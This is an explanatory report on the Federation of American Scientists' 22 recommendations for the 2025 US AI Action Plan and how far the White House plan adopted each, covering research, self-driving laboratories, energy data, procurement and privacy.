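# The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 Recommendations for the US AI Action Plan

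## What did the Federation of American Scientists send to the White House, and what was it answering?

*Securing American AI Leadership* (2025) is the response of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) to the administration's request for public ideas on the AI Action Plan. It makes 22 recommendations on subjects ranging from teacher recruitment to biological threats. FAS is a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that works on science and technology policy, and its response was one of more than 10,000 the administration received. The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. It sets out what federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead of other countries in artificial intelligence.

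### The order and the request for ideas

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser 180 days to produce a plan for doing so.

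The same order required officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had already revoked, and to drop or revise whatever stood in the way of the new policy. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on AI in government. FAS was therefore writing while officials were deciding which existing programmes to keep, and it defended such programmes in four of its 22 recommendations.

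On 6 February, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the public for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The notice listed about twenty possible topics, including chips, data centres, export controls, privacy and education. Each respondent could send one reply of at most 15 pages by 15 March, and had to agree that the government might reuse the contents "without attribution".

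FAS published its reply on 24 March. A month later, NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, released 10,068 of the replies it had collected. The plan came out on 23 July, a day after the 180-day deadline.

### How FAS put the submission together

Much of the material came from earlier FAS work. The Day One 2025 Project had gathered policy memos for whichever administration took office in January 2025, and the 2024 AI Legislative Sprint had produced proposals for Congress. The submission fits 22 recommendations into 15 pages, so most get little more than a paragraph. Sixteen link to a full memo for detail, and one, on preserving the government's public inventory of its own AI uses, links to a letter of support.

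The other five stand alone. Two propose new initiatives, a national effort on explainability (working out why AI systems produce the outputs they do) and a standard way of measuring AI's energy use. Three would support existing work. FAS wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency. It also wanted to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, and to increase AI research at the Department of Energy. The explainability proposal is by far the longest item in the submission, probably because FAS had no memo to draw on.

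The Day One memos on AI are collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, each under its own authors' names. They are separate arguments by dozens of people, not an agreed platform. FAS seems to have chosen among them with the White House in mind. The collection includes memos on health equity, bias in educational software and antitrust enforcement, but none of these became one of the submission's 22 recommendations. The wording also changed. The procurement memo's title includes the phrase "more equitable, safe, and innovative government use of AI", while the matching heading in the submission mentions only streamlining the process.

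Several memos also asked for laws, which a president cannot pass, so FAS rewrote at least five of these requests for the executive branch. The memo on a NIST Foundation, for example, asked Congress to create a nonprofit that would raise outside money for NIST. In the submission, FAS instead asked the administration to have NIST study the idea and to back the legislation. These changes made the requests easier to grant, but also smaller.

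### Trust as the route to adoption

FAS grouped its recommendations into four pillars. Five recommendations concern innovation, five concern adoption across government, schools and the energy system, and eight concern security and trustworthiness, including three on privacy. The last four are about defending existing institutions.

A claim about trust connects the items on this rather miscellaneous list. FAS accepted the administration's goal of American leadership, but argued that inventing good AI would not be enough to secure it. The economic gains arrive only when people and firms use the technology, and "without public trust, AI adoption will stall". Accidents and misuse would damage that trust further. By this reasoning, a government that watches for threats, tests AI systems and protects personal data is helping AI to spread, so even an administration that cares mainly about growth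 has its own reasons to want these safeguards.

In *Improve privacy standards to fuel AI adoption, US scientists tell government*, a reporter for the technology news site The Stack judged that the federation's advice "largely goes against" the new administration's relaxed approach to regulation. The reporter cited a speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The reporter did think industry would like some of the proposals, chiefly the NIST Foundation.

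This was a fair description of the administration's tone in early 2025, but it oversimplified FAS's position, because FAS asked for very little regulation of AI companies. Its proposed incident reporting hub and its programme for reporting energy use were both voluntary. Its firmest privacy demands applied to federal agencies and the data brokers that sell to them.

The administration also used the language of trust. OMB issued new rules for agencies on 3 April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, according to the law firm McCarter & English (2025). Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reports that OMB told agencies to foster public trust while moving faster. Putting the phrase in a title is easy, however, and a contributor to Lawfare was later still urging the government to follow its own guidance.

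The plan itself is better evidence. Its full text, available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck. The White House blamed this partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and partly on complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. So FAS and the White House agreed on much of the problem but differed more over how to solve it. The White House wanted a "try-first" culture, with regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings where firms can test new tools quickly), while FAS had emphasized monitoring and privacy.

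It is harder to say whether distrust limits adoption, and neither FAS nor the White House estimated the size of the effect. A year later, Langevin (2026) restated the argument for FAS in *Who Governs Government AI?*, citing Pew Research Center figures in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In India, 89% trusted theirs. But Pew was asking about confidence in regulators, and people can use a chatbot every day without trusting regulators. The figures even slightly weaken FAS's argument, since someone who doubts that Washington can regulate AI may take little comfort from a federal safeguard. The claim remains an assumption for the general public. It is most plausible for cautious institutions such as hospitals, where one distrustful manager can decline to buy a system for everyone.

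### The plan that came back

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* also has pillars, though only three. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, research, scientific data and the use of AI in government. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. The international diplomacy and security pillar covers exports of American AI to allies, restrictions on rivals, testing for national security risks, and biosecurity. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, put the plan's total at more than 90 federal actions.

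These actions are recommendations, not law. The plan's stated objective, in the copy of its introduction that Chiang posted, is "to articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", and it labels each group of actions "Recommended Policy Actions". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stressed that the actions are proposals and use only tools federal agencies already have. The plan cannot appropriate money or amend a statute. On the day of release, Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

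Trump signed three executive orders to coincide with the plan's release, covering data-centre permits, AI exports and what he called "woke AI" in government. The rest of the plan took longer to carry out. When the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) called OSTP's director to a hearing the following January, its members were still asking how agencies were putting the recommendations into practice.

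All three of the orders dealt with subjects on which FAS had made no recommendation, and the plan contains several more:

- **Data-centre permitting.** The White House proposed new exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land. FAS had asked only for better measurement and forecasting of AI's energy demand.
- **Chip export controls.** The plan includes location checks on advanced chips and new controls on components of chipmaking equipment.
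- **State AI laws.** Agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with a further order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **Ideological neutrality.** The government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". NIST should also delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. CSET noted that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.
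- **Open-weight models.** These are models that anyone may download and modify, and the White House wanted more American ones in use.

OSTP had listed chips, data centres, open-source development and export controls in its request, but FAS chose to write about other topics.

FAS staff gave the plan a mixed reception. Stephenson (2025), then the organisation's associate director for AI policy, posted his own assessment on Bluesky two days after the release. He welcomed the breadth of the research agenda, which covered robustness, control and evaluation as well as interpretability (the study of how models work internally). He listed the renewed attempt to block state rules under "The Bad". The Senate had recently struck a similar measure from a budget bill, and Congress was setting no federal standard.

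Cole Donovan, another FAS associate director, gave a harsher verdict in *Trump's AI Strategy Is At War With Itself* (Venkatasubramanian, Samaras and Donovan, 2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity with two academics. All three had worked in Biden's OSTP. They agreed that the country needed better datasets, evaluations and research, but objected that the same administration was destroying government datasets and cutting research funds. They also extended the point about trust abroad, arguing that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI from a government that was picking fights with them.

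In *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer called the plan "surprisingly encouraging" compared with the "regulatory apocalypse many feared", but warned that the funding for interpretability and robustness might amount to lip service.

### What a match can prove

A recommendation from FAS counts as *taken up* if the plan contains substantially the same action, and as *taken up in part* if the plan has the same aim but lacks a main component of the proposal. It counts as *absent* if the plan contains nothing comparable. This report compares the plan with what FAS asked of the White House, though the underlying memos sometimes contained larger requests to Congress. The plan's actions are only recommendations, so agencies may never carry out those that count as taken up.

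A match between the plan and a FAS recommendation also does not show that FAS influenced the plan. The terms of the request allowed officials to use replies without attribution, so the plan does not show which replies it drew on, and many of them overlapped. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, made 12 recommendations. Like FAS, it wanted an expanded National AI Research Resource and easier immigration for AI talent. It also wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute, though with a narrower mission in national security. Unlike FAS, it wrote at length about data centres and open models, and it devoted three recommendations to export controls.

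The two submissions are most alike on interpretability. Both FAS and IFP proposed a large public effort to map the inner workings of AI models, and both compared it to the Human Genome Project. FAS named DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), NIST and the National Science Foundation among the participants. IFP suggested coordinating the work through defence agencies. In the plan, the White House gave the work to DARPA, in collaboration with NIST's AI centre and the National Science Foundation. That choice is consistent with the drafters having drawn on either submission or on neither.

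The same problem arises with CSET, which, like FAS, made recommendations on incident reporting, biosecurity, the science of evaluation and federal procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise said in its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) that it was pleased to see many of its key issues reflected in Trump's executive orders. These groups cannot all have been decisive. Nor did an issue's popularity guarantee its inclusion in the plan. CSET observed that a significant number of respondents, including Google, had stressed immigration, which the plan does not address.

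Dean Ball is the one direct personal link between FAS and the plan. He wrote the FAS memo on using AI to discover new materials, then later joined OSTP and became the plan's primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Ball already knew the memo's idea, so he hardly needed the FAS submission to bring it to his attention.

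## What did FAS propose for research, computing, talent and energy, and what did the plan adopt?

FAS made eight recommendations on research, computing, talent and energy. The White House fully adopted only one, the automated materials laboratories that Dean Ball had proposed in his FAS memo. It partly adopted four: research on explaining AI models, datasets for the life sciences, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and AI research at the Department of Energy (DOE). The plan contains nothing comparable to the other three, which were a standard way to measure AI's energy use, a foundation to raise money for NIST and a visa for company founders.

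The plan omits these proposals partly because the White House limited it to agencies' existing powers and budgets, as Ball confirmed in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving government. Most of the FAS proposals would eventually need new money or a new law. But FAS had also suggested cheap first steps, such as a NIST study, and the plan omits those too.

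### Explaining what AI models do

FAS proposed a Public-Private National Initiative for AI Explainability, which the president would launch by executive order. It would work on the problem that developers may be unable to explain why an AI model produced a particular output, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training.

The most concrete part of the proposal was a set of "common tasks", in which organisers publish a well-defined problem, an open dataset and an agreed way of scoring results. Every research group works on the same problem, so anyone can see whose method does best. For example, organisers might plant a known flaw in a model and score each method on whether it finds the flaw. Explainability research needs tests like this because an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong.

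FAS also wanted open models and tools, a public collection of techniques that lists their strengths and weaknesses, and research on which explanations people find useful. DARPA would lead the research, building on a programme it ran from 2017 to 2021 to make machine learning systems explain their decisions. NIST would write the benchmarks, the National Science Foundation would fund academics and DOE would supply computing power. AI companies would share costs and give researchers access to advanced models. The administration would ask Congress for several years of funding.

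In the plan, as AGORA reproduces it, the White House recommended a DARPA-led programme with a wider technical scope, covering interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail). It also wanted these subjects prioritised in the next national AI research strategy and proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

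The FAS proposal counts as *taken up in part*. The plan includes the central research programme, but not the common tasks, the open collection of techniques, the research on users or the formal partnership with companies. This is probably because the White House justified the work mainly by defence and national security needs, while FAS also had medicine and finance in mind. An engineer testing a weapon wants to know which internal process caused a failure, while someone refused a bank loan wants a reason they can check and dispute. DARPA's research might eventually help both, but the plan does not direct the agency to study what loan applicants need.

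The wider scope has an advantage, though, because interpretability may turn out to be very hard, and some methods of control would work even on a model nobody understands. The White House set no budget or start date for the programme. FAS predicted that a "modest investment" of public funds could attract substantial private spending, but gave no figure for either.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

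Ball (2024) argued in *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics* that materials research is slow. Graduate students still mix elements by hand, test the result and try again, although there are more possible ways to arrange matter than atoms in the universe. He proposed that DOE automate the search as a repeating cycle.

An AI model trained on physics and chemistry data can predict the properties of a proposed material, or suggest a material that might have the properties a scientist wants. Robots in a "self-driving" laboratory then make the material and measure it. The measurements go back into the model as training data, which should improve its next suggestion. The robots can work day and night and run several experiments at once, while people choose the questions and supervise.

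The robots matter because predictions still have to be tested. Ball gave the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind model that identified thousands of potential new materials in 2023, all of which still needed experimental confirmation. He acknowledged that the loop would not suit every material. It works best where an experiment can be repeated with small changes in ingredients or temperature, as with thin films, polymers and many battery materials.

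Ball estimated the total cost at $130 million to $240 million. One or two pilot laboratories would account for $20 million to $40 million of that. The datasets would cost about $100 million, because DOE's existing data sits in separate, outdated systems under rules that make it hard to combine. The FAS submission summarized the proposal in one paragraph and left out the cost figures.

The White House recommended that DOE, NIST, the National Science Foundation and other agencies invest in "automated cloud-enabled labs", laboratories that scientists can use remotely. It gave much the same reason as Ball: AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. The proposal counts as *taken up*. The main changes are that several agencies share the work and that it extends beyond materials to fields including chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Including biology adds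 the risk that someone could try to use a remote laboratory to build a dangerous pathogen, which Ball's proposal had mostly avoided. He noted that a remote laboratory with equipment for making DNA must screen orders for this reason.

Trump went further on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He cited the plan's case for investing in AI-enabled science and told DOE to build a single platform joining supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. DOE had 240 days to review the available robotic laboratories and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one national problem, subject to available funding. The order is closer to Ball's original design than the plan was, because one department runs the whole process.

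DOE soon funded AI in science, announcing $320 million that would go largely to its national laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The awards, made in December 2025, included 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. By July 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) described an effort about twenty times the size of Ball's upper estimate, although it covers far more than materials.

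It is less clear whether the laboratories work well enough. Errors are a particular danger in a closed loop because a robot that contaminates a sample also feeds a false result to the model. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) asked whether such laboratories could be trusted to get their experiments right. DOE was still funding research on that question in October 2026, when it chose four robotics projects at national laboratories. One, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, will catalogue failures and check whether a robot's results are scientifically valid, as well as whether it completed the right movements, according to *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (Department of Energy, 2026).

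The source of the money is also in dispute. In an interview, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, some of what Genesis gains will be taken from other science.

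### How Ball's idea reached the plan

FAS published Ball's memo in November 2024. He made the case again in *The Future of Materials Science*, a March 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and joined OSTP in April. He told Statecraft that by late April the draft plan was about 75% similar to the final version. He had done most of the research behind it before he joined, and he thought the White House was a poor place to develop new policy, so people had to arrive with their ideas "fully baked".

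The most likely explanation is that Ball, who had proposed the self-driving laboratories, brought the idea into the plan himself. This is an inference from the timing, since he mentioned neither FAS nor the laboratories in the interview. If this is right, FAS helped mainly by publishing the memo while Ball was still outside government.

The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, and IFP also asked for such laboratories, so FAS would have to share any credit for them. IFP warned that American investment lagged behind Canada's $500 million in public and private funding. Ball sent each federal agency the passages that concerned it and then negotiated the wording, so the decision to divide the work among several agencies may not have been his.

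The case suggests that a think tank can gain more from backing the right person before they join the government than from answering a request for comments afterwards. But it is only one case, and FAS could hardly have known in 2024 which of its dozens of memo writers would draft the plan.

### Datasets for the life sciences

AI has done best in biology where good public data already existed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, learned from an archive that scientists had been filling for decades. FAS argued that there are too few such collections because researchers get little reward for preparing and sharing their data. It wanted the government to fund identifying the datasets science most needs, certifying automated methods of collecting them, and keeping the results in open repositories. Certification would help make measurements from different laboratories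 comparable.

The White House shared the ambition. It said the United States must create "the world's largest and highest quality AI-ready scientific datasets", and it gave agencies several ways to improve the supply:

- A government science committee would recommend minimum quality standards for biological and other scientific data used to train AI.
- Funding agencies would reward researchers who had released good datasets when judging their next proposals.
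- Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the datasets their AI models used, unless the data was proprietary or sensitive.
- Agencies would explore a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land.

The plan also includes measures on secure access to restricted federal data, but the FAS proposal counts as *taken up in part* because most of these actions concern data that scientists already produce. FAS wanted the government to pay for new data from experiments that laboratories otherwise had no reason to run. The genome programme would have created new data, but the White House only asked agencies to consider it.

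Genesis has since filled some of the gap. Trump's order gave DOE 120 days to identify the first datasets for its platform and to plan how to add others from universities, companies and other agencies. The December 2025 awards included $40 million for an American Science Cloud, which will distribute data and models to researchers much as the FAS repositories would have. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Foundational AI Investments* describes another project that will connect self-driving biology laboratories so they can share data.

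The closest match came in October 2026, when the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 12 awards worth $159 million in total. According to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), one will fund a team led by the University of California San Diego to make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI models can train on it. The others cover subjects as distant as fusion power and particle physics. DOE is funding some of the data FAS had in mind, but as separate projects within a programme with many other purposes.

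FAS returned to research data in 2026, when OMB proposed new rules for federal grants. Under the proposal, agencies could end a grant that no longer matched their priorities, and researchers would usually need prior approval to spend grant money on publication. FAS objected to both changes. Ending grants early would be a particular problem for large datasets, which take years to build and lose much of their value if funding stops halfway. FAS also asked OMB to make researchers publish negative results within a year of a project's end. Ball had similarly argued, when discussing self-driving laboratories, that scientists tend to publish only their successes, so others waste time repeating their failures.

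### Measuring AI's electricity use

FAS wanted better information about how much electricity AI uses. Forecasts of demand varied widely, and utilities had no standard measurements to check them against. A utility that relies on a wrong forecast may build too little and leave data centres and other customers short of power, or build too much and have its customers pay for plants they do not need.

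FAS proposed that NIST and DOE write a common method for measuring and forecasting AI's use of energy and other resources. AI developers would then report their figures voluntarily, perhaps to the Energy Information Administration, DOE's statistical agency, which would also publish forecasts. Without a common method, one company might report only the electricity its chips use, while another includes cooling and idle machines.

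The voluntary part looks weak because companies with the highest energy use would have the least reason to report it. Many developers also rent computers from cloud companies, so they may not know how much electricity their models use. FAS did not say how it would deal with either problem, though it promised further proposals on AI and energy in the following months.

The White House treated energy mainly as a supply problem. It wanted to keep existing power plants open, get more out of transmission lines and connect new sources such as geothermal and nuclear power. It also proposed faster permits for data centres and the power plants that serve them. One action, investigating how large users could manage their consumption when the grid is under strain, comes close to the FAS idea. It would require some measurement, but the plan includes no common method, reporting programme or forecast,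 so the FAS proposal is *absent*.

Ball told Statecraft that some of the public comments on data-centre power were "enormously useful" in getting him up to speed. The comments he praised were specific and ready to act on, whereas FAS asked officials to design a measurement system first. The administration may also have thought precise forecasts less urgent because it wanted to build as much as possible anyway. But even with a national push for more power, utilities still have to decide where to build and how much.

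### Computing for researchers

Universities struggle to study advanced AI because they cannot afford the computers it needs. The NAIRR pilot is meant to give them access to computing. FAS wanted the administration to make the pilot permanent by supporting a law to authorise it and including it in the president's budget request.

The White House kept the pilot and wanted to expand it. Technology companies would contribute more computing power, models and data, and the government would build a "lean and sustainable" operation to connect more researchers. Because the plan mentions neither the law nor the budget request, the proposal counts as *taken up in part*. Relying on companies also weakens one of FAS's reasons for NAIRR, which was to keep AI research from depending on a handful of large firms.

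The plan adds its own proposal to encourage a market where buyers can purchase computing power for immediate or future use, as traders do with commodities. The White House wanted this because buyers who need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts. Such a market could help a start-up that has money but cannot commit for years, though it would do less for a university department with no money.

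### New institutions at DOE and NIST

FAS also proposed a dedicated AI and computing laboratory at DOE, with several years of guaranteed funding and the freedom to hire and buy quickly. It would be modeled on ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research. The plan gives DOE a role in automated laboratories, secure computing and places to test AI systems, but it does not create a new laboratory or grant special powers. This proposal too counts as *taken up in part*.

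Genesis now does much of what FAS wanted from the laboratory. Gil directs it from the under secretary's office, where FAS had wanted to put the laboratory, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners. DOE also has an AI and Technology Office, whose aims include combining data from all 17 national laboratories and exploring a self-driving laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*. But both work through existing laboratories, and Trump's order provides neither the multi-year funding nor the hiring powers FAS requested. The order requires DOE to report each year on any further authority it needs.

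FAS modelled the proposed NIST Foundation on the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation, a nonprofit that supports DOE. Ball had hoped that nonprofit would help pay for his materials programme. Members of both parties had backed a similar foundation for NIST in the previous Congress.

The plan contains neither the study nor the support for legislation that FAS requested, so the proposal is *absent*. The plan does give NIST a long list of new work, from evaluating Chinese models to helping write standards for secure data centres, which strengthens the case for outside money. But a foundation could leave NIST partly dependent on gifts from the companies whose products it tests, so it would need firm rules about who could give and for what.

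### A visa for founders

The last proposal was a visa for foreign entrepreneurs whose AI companies develop dual-use (civilian and military) technology. FAS wanted the administration to support a law creating the visa and to have the Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce look for ways to make it easier for these founders to enter under existing rules. It noted that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading firms each had at least one immigrant co-founder.

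That is good evidence that immigrants matter to American AI, but weaker evidence for a new visa, because those founders started their companies without one. FAS did not estimate how many promising founders the current rules turn away, which would be a better test.

The plan also left out this proposal. The White House called its labour approach "worker-first" and concentrated on training people already in the country, including the electricians and technicians who build data centres. Those workers cannot replace the founders FAS wanted to attract, but training them suited the administration's politics much better than creating a new immigration route.

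## What did FAS propose for government capacity, public data and teachers, and what did the plan adopt?

The White House partly adopted five of FAS's eight recommendations on government capacity, public data and teachers, and fully adopted none. The five concerned buying AI, AI experts for the health department, the public inventory of federal AI uses, privacy-enhancing technologies and teaching. The plan contains nothing comparable to the other three, which were a centre to help state and local governments, security checks on data brokers and standards for sharing health data.

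In several of the partial matches, the White House made it easier for agencies or researchers to get AI models, staff or restricted data, but left out much of the accompanying guidance FAS wanted.

### Buying AI for federal agencies

An agency that wants to buy an AI system has to follow the government's general purchasing rules and separate guidance on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. Langevin wrote FAS's *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* after officials and vendors told her they were unsure when to assess a system's risks during a purchase. An official who waits until the contract is signed may no longer be able to demand test results from the vendor.

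She proposed that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, build a website to guide officials through each stage of a purchase. Her model was a Brazilian platform laid out like a subway map. Officials fill in a short questionnaire to get a recommended "line", or type of procurement, and each stop on the line explains the next step. The non-binding guidance would be public, so small vendors would see the same instructions as large ones.

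In the plan, as AGORA reproduces it, the White House instead proposed an "AI procurement toolbox", also run by GSA, to let any agency "easily choose among multiple models" that comply with privacy and data laws. The toolbox would help an agency that already knows it wants a language model more than one that is still deciding whether to buy AI, or how to test a specialised system for processing benefit claims. FAS's proposal counts as *taken up in part* because the plan gives GSA the job of simplifying AI purchases but omits the step-by-step guidance.

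GSA has since built something close to the toolbox. Its USAi platform lets agencies connect language models to their own software. In GovCIO's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*, the agency's AI chief said that agencies want to switch to whichever model is best for a task, which they can't do if they are locked in with one vendor. GSA staff also use USAi to draft procurement documents, according to GSA. Langevin had warned readers not to confuse this kind of project, which uses AI to help with purchasing in general, with her proposal to help people buy AI.

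USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging for it (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). In return, GSA plans to handle purchasing and testing for agencies and pass on the bulk discounts it negotiates (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). OpenAI's discounted offer has also moved from a flat fee to charging by use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). An agency that pays by use has to predict how much its staff will use the service, and experimenting adds to the bill, unlike under a flat fee.

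GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that choosing a model was only a small part of the difficulty. Officials at five agencies described problems with defining what they needed, writing contract terms, protecting government data, testing systems and estimating costs. Langevin's platform would have covered most of these. GAO also recommended that GSA and three departments systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases for other agencies to use. According to GAO, all four agreed, so part of Langevin's idea may still be carried out this way.

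A website that tracked changes to the rules for buying AI would be more useful now than when Langevin proposed it, because the rules keep changing. In April 2025 OMB issued new guidance, and in autumn 2026 GSA introduced a standard AI clause for contracts. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", which let it depart from the existing regulation without waiting for a full revision. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on earlier versions were relieved to have the clause but worried about how it would work in practice.

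### Help for state and local governments

State and local agencies have the same problem with fewer staff. They run services such as child welfare and housing, where a bad AI system can do serious harm, and federal guidance is too general to settle questions about local laws and practices. Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu (2025), in *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, pointed out that general-purpose AI models make this harder, because an office that buys access to one may have to develop its own application with it.

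FAS proposed expanding a GSA centre that already advised federal agencies. A small group of experts from universities, nonprofits and government would train state and local officials, who would share what they learned with their agencies. The experts would also help with work the officials were already doing, such as drafting a contract or choosing between bids. Agencies would share sample contracts online and would not need the centre's approval to buy anything.

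The centre could work directly with only a few of the country's tens of thousands of local governments, so its success would depend on whether the officials it trained taught others. It might still save money, because governments have wasted millions of dollars on technology they later abandoned.

The plan includes "AI Centers of Excellence", where researchers and companies would test AI products quickly, with the support of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and share the results. A county might learn something from those results, but the centres would not help it negotiate with a vendor. In the plan, the White House treats states mainly as regulators of AI and partners in job training, and says little about them as buyers. The FAS proposal is therefore *absent* from the plan.

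In July 2026, FAS made a similar proposal directly to two states, urging New Jersey and Virginia to place groups of early-career technologists in the offices responsible for their AI projects.

### AI experts for the health department

In *From Strategy to Impact*, Lewis (2024) argued that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had committees to plan its use of AI but too few specialists to carry out the plans. Lewis proposed an AI Corps of ten experts, one for each HHS agency, who would stay for one or two years. The Department of Homeland Security already had a similar corps. At the FDA, for example, the expert would look for steps in new drug reviews that AI could speed up, then run trials of the tools.

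Lewis put the cost at about $1.5 million a year, including training and travel. But ten salaries at the proposal's average of $150,000 would use up that sum, so the real cost would be higher, though still small for a department of that size. It is less certain how much one person could change at an agency as large as the National Institutes of Health. Lewis noted that a voucher that speeds up a drug review by four months is worth about $100 million. That price shows how much companies value faster reviews, but it isn't evidence that a single expert could speed them up.

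In the plan, the White House proposed a talent exchange, in which agencies would lend data scientists and software engineers to agencies that need them. This is quick and cheap, but it adds no experts to the government, and the lending agency has to work without them. Officials told GAO that access to experts was one of their difficulties, so agencies may have few to lend. The FAS proposal counts as *taken up in part* because the plan also aims to get specialists to agencies that lack them, but omits the recruitment and the pilot at HHS.

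HHS published its own AI strategy on 4 December 2025. Workforce development is one of its five pillars, according to Akin Gump's *HHS Launches AI Strategy to Modernize Operations* (2025). HHS emphasised a "OneHHS" approach, in which all its divisions would help develop a single AI infrastructure. That could spare each division the expense of building its own systems, but each would still need someone to work out what to use the shared infrastructure for.

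### The public list of government AI

Federal agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI. Trump created the requirement in his first term through Executive Order 13960, and Congress later wrote it into section 7225 of the defence authorisation act for 2023. The law makes it hard for an administration to abolish the inventory, but OMB decides how much agencies must disclose about each use. OMB expanded the disclosure requirements in 2024, and FAS wanted the new administration to keep them when it revised OMB's guidance.

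On 6 March 2025, FAS and 16 other organisations, including Mozilla, Public Citizen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to OMB and OSTP to ask for this. FAS's announcement, *Federation of American Scientists and 16 Tech Organizations Call on OMB* (2025), presented the inventory as Trump's own achievement. It also gave an example of what the extra detail revealed. The Department of Homeland Security had listed 158 active uses of AI, identified 29 of them as high-risk, and documented how it was reducing the risks of 24 of those. Readers could therefore ask about the other five, which they could not have done with a bare list of names.

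FAS also argued that the inventory helps industry by showing vendors what agencies need. FAS asked OMB to make sure agencies had the resources to complete the inventory properly.

The inventory continued after OMB replaced the 2024 guidance in April 2025. In the plan, the White House wanted GSA's toolbox to include a catalogue of how other agencies use AI, "based on OMB's pre-existing AI Use Case Inventory". In October 2026, GSA still had a page for its own 2025 inventory.

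The proposal counts as *taken up in part*. The plan relies on the inventory but includes no commitment to keep the 2024 level of detail or to fund the work. The intended reader has also changed from the public to agency officials. An official who wants to copy another agency's chatbot mainly needs to know what it does and who supplied it, while a member of the public may care more about what could go wrong and who is checking.

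### Personal data from brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people, much of it from websites and phone apps. Federal agencies are among their largest customers. FAS's *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII*, submitted to OMB in December 2024, pointed out that the Privacy Act covers personal information the government collects itself, but that no explicit guidance governed data it obtained from others.

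FAS proposed using FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. A data broker would have to pass a similar check before agencies could buy from it. It would disclose where its data came from, whether people had agreed to the sale and whether they could have their records deleted. It would also explain which datasets it had combined and how it had anonymised them. Combining datasets is risky because a few ordinary details can identify someone. FAS cited an estimate that gender, birth date and ZIP code can single out 63% of Americans.

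The plan contains no such check, so the proposal is *absent*. FedRAMP still excludes widely available services that sell commercial information to agencies, as long as they collect no federal information. Its director can make exceptions with OMB's approval, so officials could probably try the idea without a new law.

Nobody has published a full account of how much the government spends on this data. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in a presentation to California's privacy regulator, estimated the total at no less than hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their firmest figure was about $86 million for 30 contracts that the Center for Democracy and Technology had found in 2021. They believed those contracts were a small fraction of the total.

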